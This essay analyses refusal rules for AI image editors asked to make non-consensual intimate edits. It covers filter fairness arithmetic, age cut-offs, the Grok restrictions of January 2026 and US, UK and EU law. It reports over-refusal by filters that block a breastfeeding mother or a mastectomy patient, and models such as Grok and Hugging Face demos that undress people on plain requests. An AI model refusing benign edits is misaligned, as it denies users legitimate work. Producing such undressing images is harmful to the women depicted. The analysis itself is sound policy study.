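A good rule for an image editor would refuse a man who wants to see a stranger in a bikini and someone who wants to edit out a colleague's headscarf, because the stranger and the colleague have not agreed. It would allow a mother to brighten a photograph of herself breastfeeding, a patient to blur her face in a picture of her mastectomy scar before she shows it to a support group, and two men to restore an old photograph of themselves kissing.

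| Rule | Bikini | Breastfeeding | Scar | Kiss | Headscarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all sexual images of real people | Depends on the definition | Allowed, unless a filter reacts to nudity | Allowed, unless a filter reacts to nudity | Allowed, unless a filter treats it as sexual | Allowed |
| Refuse intimate edits without proof of consent | Refused | Allowed after a check | Allowed after a check | Allowed after two checks | Refused, if the rule covers religious dress |
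| Refuse if anyone looks under age | Allowed | Refused because of the baby | Allowed | Allowed if both men look adult | Allowed |
| Refuse for public figures | Allowed unless she is famous | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless she is famous |
| Apply stricter limits to groups at higher risk | Refused | Probably refused | Probably refused | Possibly refused | Refused, if the rule covers Muslim women |

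The effect of a ban on sexual images depends on what counts as sexual. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out that laws targeting explicit content don't cover edits that put someone in a bikini or remove a hijab. A developer that enforced the ban with a simple nudity detector could get four of the five requests wrong, by blocking the mother and the patient and allowing the bikini and headscarf edits.

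Only the consent rule can get all five right, but it is the hardest to operate. A ticked box doesn't prove consent. A stronger check would compare a live selfie with the face in the photograph, which the mother would pass and the man with a stranger's picture would fail. Both members of the couple would have to take part, so if one has died, the other couldn't restore the photograph. A selfie also can't show that someone agreed freely. A man who controls his girlfriend can make her take one, and in the ten-country survey almost a quarter of female victims named a current partner as the perpetrator. The check would also create a store of faces linked to intimate pictures, which would be dangerous if it leaked. It still seems the best default for edits that expose more of someone's body, provided the company deletes the selfie after the comparison.

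Age rules need a margin because software and people both misjudge ages. Suppose an age estimator is right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of four years. With a cut-off of 18, it would pass about 40% of 17-year-olds as adults. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces that to 2%, but increases the share of 22-year-olds wrongly treated as children from 16% to 77%. Nobody should object to refusing a sexual edit of a stranger, but the higher cut-off would also stop most 22-year-old women from editing their own swimwear photographs. A neutral age rule can also affect women and men differently. The median apparent age in AI Forensics' Grok sample was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men, so a cut-off of 25 would have covered more than half of the women and fewer than half of the men.

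Special protection for public figures is comparatively easy to build, because a developer can keep a list of names and faces. It would have done little on Hugging Face, where at most 5% of the sexual requests involved a recognisable person. It may be justified where the harm extends beyond the person shown, as with a candidate during an election. But a rule that protects only public figures leaves out private individuals, such as schoolteachers, who are less likely to have lawyers.

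Under the last rule, the system would refuse a doubtful edit more readily if the picture showed someone from a heavily targeted group. Some of the people wrongly refused would then belong to that group, like the mother and the patient, who are both women editing their own photographs. LGBTQ+ people report more image-based abuse than others, so the same rule would make a filter refuse a picture of two men kissing more readily than one of a man and a woman. The system would also have to guess people's gender, religion or sexuality from their pictures.

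### One filter, two groups

A hypothetical filter catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly refuses 5% of benign ones, whoever is in the picture. It receives 1,000 requests about women, 60% of them abusive, and 1,000 about men, 10% of them abusive.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 600 | 100 |
| Abusive requests refused | 570 | 95 |
| Abusive requests carried out | 30 | 5 |
| Benign requests | 400 | 900 |
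| Benign requests wrongly refused | 20 | 45 |
| Precision (share of refusals that were correct) | 96.6% | 67.9% |

The filter wrongly refuses more than twice as many requests about men as about women, because there are more benign requests about men. Someone who read only the complaints might conclude that the filter was biased against men, while someone who counted the abusive images that got through might conclude that it was failing to protect women.

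The error rates are equal for women and men, both for allowing abusive requests and for refusing legitimate ones. Precision is unequal, because a refusal is far more likely to be a mistake if the picture shows a man. Protection is also unequal if it is measured by the number of abusive images that get through per 1,000 requests, which is 30 for women and five for men.

No adjustment can make all three equal while the filter still makes mistakes and the two groups attract different proportions of abuse. If b is the proportion of requests that are abusive, t is the proportion of those that the filter catches and P is its precision, the proportion of benign requests it wrongly refuses must be:

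**f = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − P) ÷ P] × t**

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the same relation in 2017 for scores that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The first bracket is 1.5 for women and 0.11 for men. If t and P are the same for both groups, the filter must wrongly refuse benign requests about women 13.5 times as often as those about men, unless it never refuses a benign request. The proportion of requests about each group that are abusive and get through is b × (1 − t). Because b differs between the groups, equal catch rates make this proportion equal only if the filter catches every abusive request.

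To equalise protection by cutting the number of abusive images of women from 30 to five, the developer would need the filter to catch 99.2% of abusive requests about women. Without a better filter, the developer could achieve this only by refusing more requests of every kind. If wrongful refusals rose from 5% to 20% of benign requests, they would affect 80 benign requests about women instead of 20. To also lower precision for women to the 67.9% for men, the filter would have to refuse 282 of the 400 benign requests about women. This would be levelling down, because it would make the filter worse for women without helping men.

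Equal catch rates seem the right minimum, since the remaining gap of 30 to 5 comes from abusers' choices. How far a developer should go to narrow that gap depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If carrying out an abusive request does 20 times as much harm as refusing a benign one, the model should refuse whenever the chance of abuse exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it does only four times as much harm, the cut-off rises to 20%.

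A vague request for a swimwear picture may give the filter no clue to the requester's purpose. In the example, the chance of abuse is 60% if the picture shows a woman and 10% if it shows a man. If the filter refuses requests with more than a 5% chance of abuse, it refuses both. If the cut-off is 20%, it refuses only the one about a woman, although the developer has weighed the harms in the same way for everyone. A woman could fairly object that she can't edit her holiday photographs because of what strangers do to other women. Better evidence about the request would reduce this conflict. If a selfie check shows that the requester is the person in the picture, abuse becomes much less likely for either gender, and there is less reason to take gender into account.

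The table groups mistakes by the person in the picture, but the requester receives the refusal. For example, a male wedding photographer may be wrongly refused when his request involves a picture of a woman. Developers should therefore also count wrongful refusals by the requester's demographic group, at least where users have volunteered that information.

### Filters that misjudge the people they protect

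Real filters rarely have equal error rates. If the filter in the example wrongly refused 15% of benign requests about women instead of 5%, it would refuse 60 of those requests, and women would replace men as the group with more wrongful refusals.

An early example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data, and reported that this made the word "woman" appear 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often. If the two words had been equally common before, women's share of mentions would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. OpenAI suggested that the original pictures may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, or that the filters may have been biased. It corrected much of the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture the filters had removed most often. The filtering changed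 whom the model learned to draw, which is a different effect from refusing a user's request, but the cause is similar.

Filters that screen finished images have shown the same weakness. The journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested commercial image classifiers for the Guardian in 2023. The tools rated ordinary pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men, and flagged a medical photograph of a breast examination. When Mauro photographed himself bare-chested and then in a bra, one tool rated the second picture as much more suggestive, although it showed less skin. Such tests use few pictures, and the companies have since updated their products, so the results are better evidence that these errors can happen than of how common they are.

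Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. *OVERT*, published in 2025, contains 4,600 such prompts for text-to-image models in nine categories of risk. It also includes 1,785 harmful prompts, because a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. *OVERT* found that over-refusal was common among leading models. But it uses written prompts, whereas most of the abuse described here starts with a photograph, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still refuse to brighten the mother's picture.

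Evaluators can test a filter for bias by submitting matched pairs of requests, such as two men kissing and a man and a woman kissing, in the same pose and setting. Because every request is benign, running thousands of them doesn't raise the legal obstacles that tests for abusive images do. The samples need to be large. If the filter refused 6% of the same-sex requests and 3% of the others, 300 of each would leave a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points on the 3-point difference, too wide to rule out chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 1.8 points.

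Checking real users' requests is harder, since that could mean recording their race, health or sexuality. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now allows developers to process such data to find and correct biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Generated couples would be adequate for the kissing test, so that test would not justify collecting users' sexual orientation. Studying which users are wrongly refused in practice might qualify.

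### What the restrictions on Grok achieved

X has the fullest public record of a company tightening its rules. On 9 January 2026, it limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and on 15 January it announced it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% on 13 and 14 January.

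The share of images in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%. Before the restriction there were 113 such images for every 100 others, and afterwards there were at most 11, a drop of about 90%. The number of images in minimal attire probably fell further, because verified users went from producing 22% of all images to producing virtually all of them. If they kept using Grok at the same rate and few other people subscribed, total output fell by 78% and images in minimal attire by about 96%.

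It is uncertain how much of this was due to refusals. The paywall can explain a fall in the total but not in the share, unless subscribers had different tastes from other users. The craze may also have been fading, and public anger may have discouraged some people from asking. AI Forensics says only that the fall suggests X had introduced some safeguards. A log of refused requests would help answer this. If people were still asking for bikini edits in mid-January and Grok was refusing, the safeguards were working. If the requests had stopped, the safeguards may still have contributed, since people tend to give up on a tool that keeps refusing.

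AI Forensics also criticises the paywall itself, because it made money from the ability to undress people instead of removing that ability. The harm to the woman in the picture is the same whether or not the requester has a subscription. A paywall may deter users who don't want to link their names and bank cards to such requests, but a filter can protect her from those who subscribe anyway.

The restrictions applied mainly to Grok's replies on X. Grok's own website and app had offered a mode for adult content since August 2025, and people used it to make images and videos far more explicit than anything in the public replies. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted politicians or people who appeared to be minors. AI Forensics doesn't explain how it chose the conversations,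 so they are a poor guide to how people generally use the app. It also reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, five days after X's announcement.

One reason for the gap may be legal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks their features create, but in January it did not cover Grok's separate website and app. The company therefore had more reason to fix X than the website and app, and an auditor who checked only X would have concluded that the fix worked.

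Even if every user had moved from the public replies to the app, some women would have been better off. An edit posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of her followers and invites others to join in. The same image on a stranger's phone wrongs her too, but she may never see it.

### Moving to another tool

A refusal prevents an image only if the requester doesn't get it somewhere else. Seven of the nine Hugging Face models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested undressed a person in response to a plainly worded request, with no tricks to get around safeguards. Someone who tried two of the nine at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that complied. If four of those seven began to refuse, someone who tried three of the nine at random would still have a 76% chance.

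Refusals can nevertheless prevent a good deal of harm, because not everyone keeps looking. If m is the share of refused requesters who try another tool and c is the chance that the other tool complies, then:

**share of images prevented = 1 − (m × c)**

If 40% of casual users try another tool and seven in nine of them succeed, the refusal prevents about 69% of the images they wanted. If 90% of determined users try elsewhere with the same success rate, it prevents only 30%. Nobody has measured what share of refused users try another tool. In the 2026 adult survey, people who made AI-generated sexual images most often said they were experimenting or showing off, which suggests that many would not go to much trouble. A former partner who wants revenge probably would. This difference affects how harm is distributed as well as the total. If determined abusers more often target women they know,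 refusals will prevent a larger share of the images made as jokes than of those made to coerce someone.

Open models make the problem worse, but many people use them through free browser demos, which a host can control. Hugging Face's policy already forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, though Bouchaud and Semenzin found almost no checks in the demos' code. A filter run by the platform would cover every demo on its servers, whatever the creators had done. It would have to be good, because a biased filter would make the same mistakes in every demo, and a breastfeeding mother whose images it wrongly blocked would have no alternative.

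### The law in December 2026

The main laws differ in whether they apply to the person who makes an image, the person who shares it or the company that supplies the tool.

| | Making a fake of an adult | Sharing it | Supplying the tool | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime | Not covered by the Act | 48 hours |
| United Kingdom | Crime, as is requesting one | Crime | Crime | 48 hours |
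| European Union | National crime only has to cover images later made public | National laws must make it a crime | Banned | None fixed |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the image is real or synthetic. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake but doesn't publish it or threaten to, and it does not require developers to refuse any requests.

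English law goes further by also covering the person who requests the image. The offences of creating and requesting a synthetic intimate image of an adult took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Parliament had passed them the previous summer, and the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes their start to the Grok controversy. Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, explains that the image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person and to show an adult "in an intimate state". *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes a government plan to make both priority offences under the Online Safety Act, which would strengthen platforms' duty to prevent them.

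A new UK offence covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudifying tool (*Purported intimate image generators*). DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists the generator offences and new take-down processes among the changes in force, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance published on 15 October. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet sets out the 48-hour removal duty. On 9 September, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images in place.

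In the EU, a 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce sexually explicit fakes and then make them public. AI Forensics objects to the requirement that the images be made public, because it leaves out people who make an image and show it to no one, or only to a few people. The AI Act's new ban on nudification apps regulates the systems instead. The European Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026, the final regulation dates from 8 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

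The ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. General image editors can therefore be illegal as well as nudifying apps, and an editor that undresses people on a plainly worded request seems an obvious candidate.

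The ban also covers use, but only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as targeting users who create such images, but a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph is probably outside it. He may still be breaking national criminal law.

The ban would not require a model to refuse any of the five requests. The explanatory text excludes from the ban realistic pictures of partial nudity that don't reveal intimate parts, which covers an ordinary bikini edit. Removing a headscarf doesn't reveal intimate parts either. Brightening the breastfeeding photograph is lawful because it doesn't increase exposure, and so is blurring the patient's face. The couple's kiss is not sexually explicit. Whether a model refuses the two abusive edits therefore depends on the developer's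 own policy. The law counts exposed female breasts as intimate parts but not male ones, so a system that made men topless but refused to do the same to women would comply. This distinction reflects a difference in how much harm the same edit usually does to women and men, but the explanatory text doesn't explain how it applies to trans or non-binary people.

Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the abuse or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The European Union sets no maximum compliance rate, and its ban does not penalise a company for refusing too much. Medical and consensual uses remain lawful, but no company has to offer them. A company that fears a fine therefore has good reason to set its filter too strictly, and the mother and the patient would be wrongly refused.

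The fines could be large for big companies and small for others. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudifying app with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a business expense. An order to withdraw the app would affect them more, provided a regulator could find them.

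It is also unclear how the ban applies to open models. A developer has to guard against foreseeable misuse that needs no "significant technical modification", but people can fine-tune a model on pictures of one woman in about 15 minutes, which may or may not count as significant. The regulation also requires corrective measures only to be reasonable for the way a company releases its system, including open-source releases. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open models and the gateway pages that link politicians' portraits to nudifying tools. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European network of digital rights groups, criticises the ban as rushed and notes that companies can still export systems that are illegal within the EU.

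The European Commission may answer some of these questions in guidelines, and is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Newpost's *Η ΕΕ απαγορεύει το ψηφιακό «γδύσιμο» ανθρώπων χωρίς συγκατάθεση* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta to carry out checks on nudifying apps. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium has chosen its telecommunications regulator for the central role, but its parliament has not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law.
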